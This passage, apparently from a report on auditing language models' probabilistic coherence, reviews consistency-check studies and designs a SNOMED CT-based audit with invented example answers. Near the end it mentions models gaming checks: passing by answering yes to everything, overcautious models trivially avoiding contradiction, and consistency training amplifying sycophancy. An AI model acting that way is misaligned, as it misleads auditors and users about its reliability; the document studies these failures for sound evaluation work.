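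| Check | Strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | The sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of one question | Two answers differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, with time | Rank correlation with the year is below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule for events A and B | P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

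The third check is closest to an implication chain. If more than 10,000 people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2032, then more than 10,000 will have done so by 2036, so a model's forecast of the total must not fall between those years. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every check except Bayes' rule. The threshold for Bayes' rule is stricter than it looks because the violation score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4 is five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

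Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decide again after they made each suspect's record clearly better or clearly worse in ten different ways. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. They suggest that this rate is low because each case has only a few features, so the model can apply a simple rule.

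Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and automated it. They took questions from prediction markets, and others generated by a language model from news articles, and had a language model turn them into groups of logically related questions, such as "P", "Q", "P and Q" and "P or Q". Each check used 500 groups, and each forecaster answered every question separately. They measured incoherence by an arbitrageur's profit, but let prices move as the arbitrageur traded, so their figures are on a different scale from profits at fixed prices. A group failed if the profit reached 0.01, which is the profit when a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. At fixed prices, the same pair gives a profit of 0.05.

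By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 percent of negation checks on the market questions and 52 percent on the news questions. It failed 27 and 18 percent of implication checks. The lower rates don't show that the model handles implication better than negation, because implication checks are easier to pass. A negation check requires two probabilities to add up to 1, while an implication check requires only that one be no larger than the other. When the premise is much less likely than the conclusion, both answers can be well off and the implication check still passes.

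Later models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed almost perfectly to 1. They also found that 19 percent of Jev's negation pairs, and 12 percent of Qwen's written ones, missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.1. At roughly the same threshold, o1-mini failed more than half the time. But o1-mini was answering forecasting questions, while Jev and Qwen were classifying short texts, which may explain part of the difference.

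### Pairs look better than sums

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence across whole panels of questions. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for forecasts about the next one. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. Across all the prompt variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

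GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of them. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to change by about 0.2 to make them coherent. Only GPT-OSS-120B had five passes for each stock-day, and Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the models would rank the same under other prompts.

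More logical links between the questions raised the profit. When the model also gave probabilities for joint events, such as stock A falling in one range and stock B in another, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Asking more questions could account for part of that rise, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how they were linked. The linked sets included a probability for one of stock A's ranges and all four joint probabilities that must add up to it. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges of stock A, so none of the sums was complete. The mean profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.002, as large as GPT-OSS-120B's whole profit on the original 14 questions.

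An auditor may learn little from implication checks alone, as the experiment on Jev shows. Li and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 questions from medical research. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. For a pair of sentences, the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Jev's ten answers to each item included the probabilities that each label applies, that it does not apply, and that one of the other two applies. These answers allow many implication checks, because "the label is X" implies "the label is not Y". Jev failed 8.4 percent of the checks by more than 0.05, compared with 14.5 percent for Qwen's next-word probabilities.

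Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, and to 1.14 on average. Exactly one in three single-label statements is true, but Jev gave them an average probability of 0.38. This excess counts once in a negation pair and three times in the sum over the labels, where the average gaps were 0.064 and 0.141 respectively. An implication check only requires one probability to be no higher than another, so the excess often causes no violation. Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to only 0.71. For 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen rated "no" more likely than "yes" both on whether a label applied and on whether it didn't.

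Jev's errors also depended on its confidence. Its average gap on negation pairs was 0.142 where its first answer was near 0.5 and 0.018 where that answer was near 0 or 1. Qwen's next-word probabilities were about as incoherent when the model was confident as when it was not, so an auditor can't assume that confident answers are safe to skip.

### Prompts, grouping and repetition

Most of the incoherence in these studies is systematic. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness could account for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases. Jev's average gap on negation pairs was about five times what variation between its repeated answers would produce. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five answers before computing the arbitrage profit helped only modestly, because 95 percent of the answers had not varied. Repeating queries lets an auditor remove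 false failures, but it will not make these models look much more coherent.

Small changes to the prompt had much larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Notes of this kind raised incoherence by up to a factor of ten. The most harmful were one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of "around 70%", and one in which the person said they felt really optimistic. Even mentioning morning coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent had a significant effect.

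Useful information had mixed effects on coherence. Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to count the returns itself and then adjust the result by judgment made its answers much less coherent, as did giving it a news headline about the company. The headline may have reduced coherence because it leaves more to judgment, and the model makes that judgment anew in each session.

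Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated its incoherence, and what remained was about the size that rounding would cause. In a single prompt, the model can assign probabilities to the four basic ranges and add them to answer the other questions. To be coherent across separate sessions, it has to arrive at the same four probabilities each time without access to its other answers.

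If users will ask their questions separately, an auditor should ask them separately too. An auditor who put related questions into one prompt would pass GPT-OSS-120B on this panel, but people who asked the same questions one at a time would still get contradictory answers. A shared prompt also lets each answer depend on the auditor's other questions, so the guarantees of testing theory no longer apply.

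Combining unrelated statements in one prompt saves money but can make a model's answers less coherent. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it answered about an event and its complement together, but less coherent when the two events in a prompt had only a loose logical connection. Jev gave practically the same answers whether it received its ten questions together or separately, and its average gap on negation pairs was 0.064 either way. The effect of grouping evidently varies between models, so auditors have to measure it for each model.

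Repairing one kind of incoherence in language models has not reliably repaired others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a base model several related questions, works out which coherent answers an arbitrageur would bet on, and reports those instead. It became more consistent on the checks it used for these corrections, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A model that has learned to pass the check an auditor usually runs may therefore be no more coherent on others.

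### Whether coherent models are more accurate

Among the 15 models in the stock study, the more coherent ones tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the mean squared error of the models' forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold.

Paleka and colleagues found that implication checks are a weak guide to forecasting accuracy. Across their forecasters, incoherence on these checks had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.51 on the market questions and 0.21 on the news questions. A general knowledge test did slightly better, at 0.55 and 0.38, and checks on conditional probability did much better, at 0.92 and 0.71. The set of forecasters was small, and stronger models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. On this evidence, an auditor who wants to use coherence as a proxy for accuracy should not rely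 on implication checks.

Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks while giving its users no information, if it answered 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about a label's complement.

### When coherence means different things

Dies and colleagues found that the share of exactly coherent cases never exceeded 0.206 percent across twelve models and three subjects. This looks like the worst result of all, but the study gives both "belief" and "coherent" special meanings.

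The study measures a model's beliefs with a probe rather than from the model's answers. The researchers trained the probe on statements that were true, false or neither. Statements of the last kind were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. If the probe classifies a new statement P as true, the model counts as believing it. The researchers then paired P with every other statement x that the probe did not classify as false, and applied the probe to the sentence "Given x, P." A pair is coherent if a single joint probability distribution could produce the readings for P, x and the conditional sentence.

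The rule for conditionals makes this test very strict. If x is false, the conditional counts as neither true nor false; otherwise, it has the same status as P. So if the probe gives x no chance of being false, its three probabilities for the conditional must exactly match those for P, or the case counts as incoherent. Most failures were of this type, with the probe putting more weight on "false" or "neither" for the conditional than the rule allows. Two statements about the locations of different cities usually have no logical connection, so the test mainly measures whether the words "Given x" change the probe's reading of P.

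The distances from coherence in the same study are more informative. The median adjustment needed to make a case coherent was 0.015 per probability for city locations, 0.052 for drug uses, and 0.062 for word meanings. The table lists these definitions alongside those of the other studies.

| Study | Source of the probabilities | What has to fit together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | Median of several written forecasts | Related forecasts, within a margin | GPT-4 fails 11 to 59% of cases, depending on the check |
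| Paleka and colleagues | Written forecasts, asked separately | Small groups of related forecasts, within a margin | o1-mini fails 18 to 66%, depending on the check and the questions |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Written forecasts, one per session | All 14 forecasts for a stock-day | Mean arbitrage profit from 0.002 to 0.199 |
| Li and colleagues | Jev's own output; two readouts of Qwen | A statement and its negation | Average gap of 0.064 for Jev; 0.293 and 0.122 for Qwen |
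| Dies and colleagues | A probe of internal activity | Readings for P, x and "Given x, P" | At most 0.206% exactly coherent; median adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 |

Some of these figures can be compared by how much the answers must change, on average, to become coherent. If the probabilities given to a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, moving each by half the gap restores coherence. The average change is 0.032 for Jev and 0.061 for Qwen's written answers, compared with 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B on 14 linked questions about a stock. Stock questions may be unusually easy to answer coherently, because the model sees the same 60 numbers each time and can base every answer on the same frequencies. The probe figures can't be compared this way, because they average over nine probabilities and concern readings that no user sees.

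### From failure rates to distance

A one-sided tester would quickly reject most of the models in these studies. If only failures by more than 0.05 count, a model with Jev's failure rate on implication checks would have about a 1 percent chance of passing 50 independent checks. An auditor would learn little from such a rejection and would do better to measure how large the incoherence is.

The failure rates also give lower bounds on the distance from coherence, but only for the answers that the researchers collected. The three label probabilities for an item must sum to 1, and Jev's summed to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. At least one answer must change on each of those items, so at least 33 percent of Jev's 480 answers about single labels must change. However, if the average excess is spread evenly over the three labels, each probability changes by only 0.047.

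Extending such results to other statements is much harder, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to reveal inconsistencies. Paleka and colleagues, for instance, had a language model score up to 2,000 combinations of questions for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check that combined several questions. This makes the questions sensible, but the resulting failure rate describes only those 200 combinations, because they were not drawn at random from a larger set.

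The chess experiments show how much the choice can matter. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored artificial positions, and Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of them. When they swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from real games, the evaluation changed by that much in only 0.4 percent. A search program that looked for bad cases found changes above 0.75 about nine times as often as random sampling did, but it found fewer changes above 0.05. Whether the search found more failures than random sampling therefore depends on how large a change counts as a failure.

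None of these studies samples from a large, explicit list of statements with a known implication network to put an upper limit on the share of answers that would have to change for the answers to be coherent. Dies and colleagues come closest in scale. They used about 1,000 to 1,600 statements for each model and subject, and examined every eligible pair, up to a million at a time. But they tested each pair separately, and they note that this does not establish that one distribution could produce all the readings.

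## Designing a belief audit and stating its result

To put an upper limit on a model's distance from coherence, an auditor needs a long list of statements with known implications. SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses, procedures and other clinical facts, can supply one. Its September 2023 US Edition has 370,014 concepts (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*). "Is-a" links lead from each concept to more general ones, as from viral pneumonia to pneumonia. An auditor could use SNOMED CT to test whether a model's yes-or-no answers are less than 1 percent away from coherence. The worked example here uses the real size of the list with invented model answers.

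### From a terminology to a list of statements

The auditor first has to turn each concept into a statement. For example, "viral pneumonia" can become "In 2025, at least one patient in Iceland had viral pneumonia", and for a procedure, "had" becomes "underwent". If one concept is a kind of another, the statement about the first implies the statement about the second. Iceland is small enough that many rare conditions probably didn't occur there that year, so a sensible model's answers will include many yeses and many noes.

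The template also determines the logical form of the rules. If the statements described a single patient, some rules would have two premises. For example, a patient who has pneumonia, and whose pneumonia comes from bacteria, has bacterial pneumonia. Some diagnoses would also exclude each other. Neither kind of rule holds for Iceland as a whole, because one patient can have the pneumonia and another the bacterial infection. The remaining rules are almost all single-premise implications, which take much less work to test. The exception is that when the subtypes of a condition cover all its cases, a model that accepts the condition must accept at least one subtype. The audit can't test this rule because the is-a links don't record whether the subtypes cover every case.

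Other terminologies mix implications with other kinds of links. The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, has both is-a and "regulates" links, as Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. Regulating glucose metabolism is not a kind of glucose metabolism, so an auditor who treated every link as an implication would create false rules.

Next, the auditor adds the implications that follow from chaining other implications together. SNOMED International's *Enabling Subtype Testing* describes a script that does this for SNOMED CT and produces more than 6.5 million pairs. That count may come from a different release, but taking 6.5 million as the total gives about 17.6 implications per statement.

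The auditor in this example gives all statements equal weight. Weights based on use would suit a hospital better, and they could be obtained from records like the 567 million diagnosis records that Hao and colleagues analysed. But the tester for unequal weights would need about 61,000 draws, ignoring constants. With either weighting, the result applies only to the listed statements. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

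### Choosing the sample

If the model is at least 1 percent from coherence, at least 3,700 of the 6.5 million implications (0.057 percent) fail. The auditor can rule this out with 95 percent confidence if about 10,500 queries reveal no failures, whether the auditor samples implications or statements. The auditor samples implications because the checks are then independent, which allows a simple interval for the failure rate. In a sample of statements, one wrong answer about "infection" could cause dozens of failures.

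The auditor must also allow for random variation in the answers. If a single answer has a 1 percent chance of deviating from the model's usual one, the first answers reveal a real contradiction at least 98 percent of the time. This raises the minimum to about 5,400 checks, all of which must pass. Even a good model, with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent, would fail this audit about 41 percent of the time.

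The auditor therefore plans 12,000 checks and allows two confirmed failures. The same model then passes about 88 percent of the time, while a model that is 1 percent from coherence passes at most 4 percent of the time. The cost is 24,000 queries, plus follow-ups. (If the developer had committed to a complete set of coherent answers beforehand, 299 queries would be enough.)

The auditor writes all this down before the first query, along with the rules for refusals and failed checks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such preregistration best practice. It also recommends adjusting prompts on data not used for the final result, so the auditor settles the wording on a few hundred other statements. The auditor then draws the 12,000 implications in secret and asks each question in a separate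 session.

### Following up the failures

Suppose 120 checks fail. Random variation alone could produce nearly that many, so the auditor asks about both statements in each failed pair seven more times and takes the majority of the new answers. This takes 1,680 queries and leaves 13 failures, where the model's usual answer is yes to the premise and no to the conclusion. In each case, either the model's answers contradict each other or the listed implication is false.

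False implications can easily cause more failures than real contradictions do. If 1 percent of the 6.5 million implications are wrong, that is 65,000. Suppose the model accepts the premise and denies the conclusion in a tenth of them, perhaps because its medical beliefs are more accurate than the list. This produces 6,500 false failures, while a true failure rate of 0.01 percent produces only 650 real ones. In 12,000 checks, the auditor would expect about twelve false failures and one real one.

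Chaining links multiplies the errors. If a concept with nine subtypes is falsely linked to a concept with 14 supertypes, up to 150 implications on the completed list are wrong. About 430 such links would make 1 percent of the list wrong.

Hao and colleagues compiled 48 wrong is-a links and 407 missing ones, all confirmed by experts and still uncorrected in the 2023 edition. These don't give an error rate, because the researchers found them with programs that search for suspicious cases. For *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*, an expert reviewed a random sample of 100 concepts from SNOMED CT's section on specimens and found problems in 14, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 22 percent. In the older audits that *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* reviews, between 4.6 and 15.4 percent of the concepts in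 various groups had errors. But a concept can have an error in its definition while all its is-a links are correct, so the share of wrong links could be much lower.

Program-generated lists are likely to be worse. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* reports that experts accepted 118 of 150 links a program had proposed adding to SNOMED CT. The other 21 percent were wrong, although the proposed links were harder cases than most existing ones. An auditor without a terminology could have an off-the-shelf model decide which statements imply which, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues did in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024). Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging such a model. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found a considerable number of label errors in every dataset it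 examined.

The auditor needs to review only the failures, because a false implication that passes adds nothing to their count. The correct implications on a completed list also form a complete list, because if "A implies B" and "B implies C" are both correct, then "A implies C" is correct and already on the list. The link between failures and corrections therefore still holds for the correct implications, and the auditor can keep dividing by all 6.5 million implications.

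The review must not favour the model, so the auditor mixes the 13 failed pairs with pairs that passed and asks two experts separately whether, in each pair, every case of the first condition is a case of the second. The experts don't see the model's answers. The auditor discards a failure only if both experts call the implication wrong. Some of the added pairs should have known answers, so that the auditor can measure how often the experts are wrong.

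Suppose the experts reject 11 of the 13 implications. Two confirmed failures remain, and the model passes.

### From two failures to a limit

The auditor can now calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. With x failures in k checks, the exact 95 percent limit is the rate u at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time:

sum over i from 0 to x of C(k, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(k − i) = 0.05

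Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of k. For two failures in 12,000 checks, u is 0.052 percent. Dividing by 0.98 allows for contradictions that the first answers missed, and multiplying by 17.6 implications per statement gives a distance of at most 0.94 percent. Without the expert review, the 13 failures would have raised this limit to 3.1 percent.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level but is often wider than necessary. The usual normal approximation would give a limit of 0.65 percent here, which is too low. Its accuracy depends mainly on the number of failures, and there are only two in the twelve thousand checks.

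The auditor also needs a rule for refusals, because the model might decline to answer statements about overdoses or give an answer that the auditor's program can't read as yes or no. If the auditor counted every refusal as a failure, and 1 percent of checks included one, the limit would rise to about 21 percent. It is better to treat refused statements as blanks. In a network of single-premise implications, coherent answers to some of the statements can always be extended to the rest, so leaving a statement blank doesn't create a contradiction. The certificate then covers only the statements that the model answers.

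The auditor should also report what share of statements the model refuses to answer, based on a separate random sample. Five refusals among 1,000 statements would put that share below 1.05 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even if every refused answer later needed correcting, the distance over the whole list would then be below about 2 percent. Confidence in this combined limit is only 90 percent, because either of its two parts could be wrong.

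### Ending the audit early

An auditor who recalculates the limit after every check, and stops as soon as it is low enough, will pass too many models. The limit falls slowly while checks pass and jumps when one fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such jumps in sampling rare harmful outputs. Suppose the auditor stops after 5,400 checks if there are no confirmed failures, after 8,500 if there is one, and after 11,300 if there are two. The chance of passing a model that is 1 percent from coherence is at most 5 percent at each stopping point, but the chance of passing it at any of the three is about 9 percent.

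An auditor can safely stop early and fail the model at the third confirmed failure, because the remaining planned checks cannot change that result.

An auditor who wants to be able to pass a model early needs an interval that remains valid whenever the audit ends. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a margin of error intended to hold at every sample size at once. After 12,000 checks this margin is 1.6 percentage points, far too wide for an audit that depends on failure rates below 0.06 percent.

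A betting method works much better when failures are rare. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model is at least 1 percent from coherence. Every passed check multiplies the stake by 1.00046, and every confirmed failure divides it by 5.6. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore pass the model as soon as the stake reaches 20.

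| Confirmed failures | Checks needed if the auditor fixes the number in advance | Checks needed if the auditor may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 8,500 | 10,300 |
| 2 | 11,300 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 13,900 | 17,800 |

Being able to stop at any time requires about a quarter more checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies the same principle when language models label every item and people check a random selection. The resulting interval is valid at any stopping time. This could help an auditor who has more failed pairs than the experts can review.

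*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends only on the data and a prior assumption about the failure rate, not on why the auditor stopped. The auditor gets a probability that depends on the prior, rather than a guarantee that holds for every model. The method also assumes that the questions come from a well-defined population and that the model doesn't change during the evaluation. Choosing questions in response to earlier answers can break the first assumption.

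### When the result expires

The result applies to one version of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model's capabilities may differ materially between providers, and that a provider can alter the model's behavior by changing the configuration. The auditor should therefore record the provider and settings as well as the version.

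After an update, the distance from coherence can grow by no more than the share of answers that changed. An auditor who kept a secret random sample of the old model's answers can use it to put an upper bound on that share. If the new model's usual answer matches the old model's on all 2,995 sampled statements, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of answers changed. A major update would probably change far more, and the auditor would then have to audit the new model from scratch.

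The list of implications changes too. Of the 812 missing SNOMED CT links that experts had confirmed in earlier studies, 368 were no longer missing from the 2023 edition. The US National Library of Medicine lists an International Edition dated November 2026. The Gene Ontology lost 4,173 terms in three years, about a tenth of the total, and Aleksander and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an analysis to cite the release. A certificate should also cite the release that its implications came from.

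### Other uses for the same queries

With about 25,000 queries, the auditor could instead ask for probabilities in small groups of related questions, such as 14 questions about one patient's possible diagnoses. A linear program then finds the exact arbitrage profit for each group. This detects probabilities that don't add up correctly, which the implication checks miss. It also distinguishes well between models. Andrews and Sarkar used only 1,400 answers for most of their 15 models, and the difference in arbitrage profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in forecasting accuracy was clear for only 32.

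A third option is to search for failures. Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new questions based on the results of earlier ones. The search gives developers examples to fix. If it finds 1,000 contradictory pairs that share no statements, the distance is at least 1,000/370,014, or 0.27 percent. But a search that finds nothing gives no upper limit on the distance, because it may have missed failures.

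| Design, with about 25,000 queries | What a good result certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random implications | Fewer than 1 percent of the answers on the whole list need to change | Wrong sums and rules missing from the list |
| 1,800 random groups of 14 questions, none with a profit above 0.01 | Fewer than 0.17 percent of all such groups have a profit above 0.01 | Contradictions between groups |
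| Targeted search | Nothing | How common failures are |

The second row requires the auditor to draw the groups at random from a defined list. The random implications are the best use of the budget for a hospital that wants one number for the whole terminology. A hospital that relies on the model's probabilities for individual patients would learn more from the groups. A search is a useful addition to either, if the auditor keeps the failures it finds out of the random sample's count.

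### Models trained to be coherent

Developers can also use consistency checks in training. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit on computer-generated events as a training penalty. If the same event appears in several wordings, disagreements between them also raise the penalty.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, describe a more general method. A scoring function gives a set of related answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training maximises

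usual training objective + λ × average consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The usual objective has to stay in the formula because a model can be consistent in useless ways. Pres and colleagues mention models that become so cautious that they trivially avoid contradiction. In the Icelandic audit, a model could pass by answering yes to every statement. The auditor should therefore report the share of yes answers and include some statements whose truth is known.

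Training may fix inconsistencies that its checks don't cover. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its arbitrage violations fell, although they had not trained for consistency. The corrections that Paleka and colleagues tried didn't reliably carry over to other checks, but those corrections changed answers after the model had produced them, so the result may not apply to training. Training may also make bad behavior more consistent. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in models built for the experiment.

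An auditor can still test a model trained on SNOMED CT's implications, because a fresh random sample from the same list gives a valid result for that list. If the model has learned the whole hierarchy, its answers are coherent with it. But a good result is then much weaker evidence of coherence in general than it might have been before training. To test for that, the auditor needs kinds of check that the developer didn't train on, because new examples of the old check would not reveal whether the model had learned only the old template. For example, the auditor could ask for probabilities about a single patient instead of "at least one patient in Iceland", and test whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses sum to at most 1.

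### The certificate

A certificate for the invented model could read:

> From 1 to 3 December 2026, the auditor tested model M, version 3.1, as served by provider P with the attached prompt. The test used 12,000 implications drawn uniformly at random from a list of 6.5 million. The listed implications link 370,014 equally weighted statements about patients in Iceland, based on SNOMED CT (US Edition, September 2023). With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 percent of the model's usual yes-or-no answers to these statements, excluding refusals, would have to change to satisfy every correct implication on the list. This assumes that the model stayed the same throughout, that sessions shared no information, that single answers deviate from the usual ones independently and at most 1 percent of the time, and that the experts rejected only false implications.

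A press release might shorten this to:

> Auditors asked model M 12,000 medical questions and proved that it is 99 percent consistent. Doctors can rely on at least 99 percent of its advice, now and after future updates.

| Claim | Error |
|---|---|
| "model M" | The result applies to one version, provider and prompt. |
| "12,000 medical questions" | The auditor compared pairs of answers about which conditions and procedures occurred in Iceland. None concerned the right treatment or dose. |
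| "proved" | A model that is 1 percent from coherence has up to a 4 percent chance of passing. |
| "99 percent consistent" | The 1 percent is a limit on how many answers would have to change. It covers only the listed implications. |
| "rely on at least 99 percent of its advice" | Coherent answers can be false. A model that says yes to every statement would pass. |
| "after future updates" | An update can change any number of answers. |
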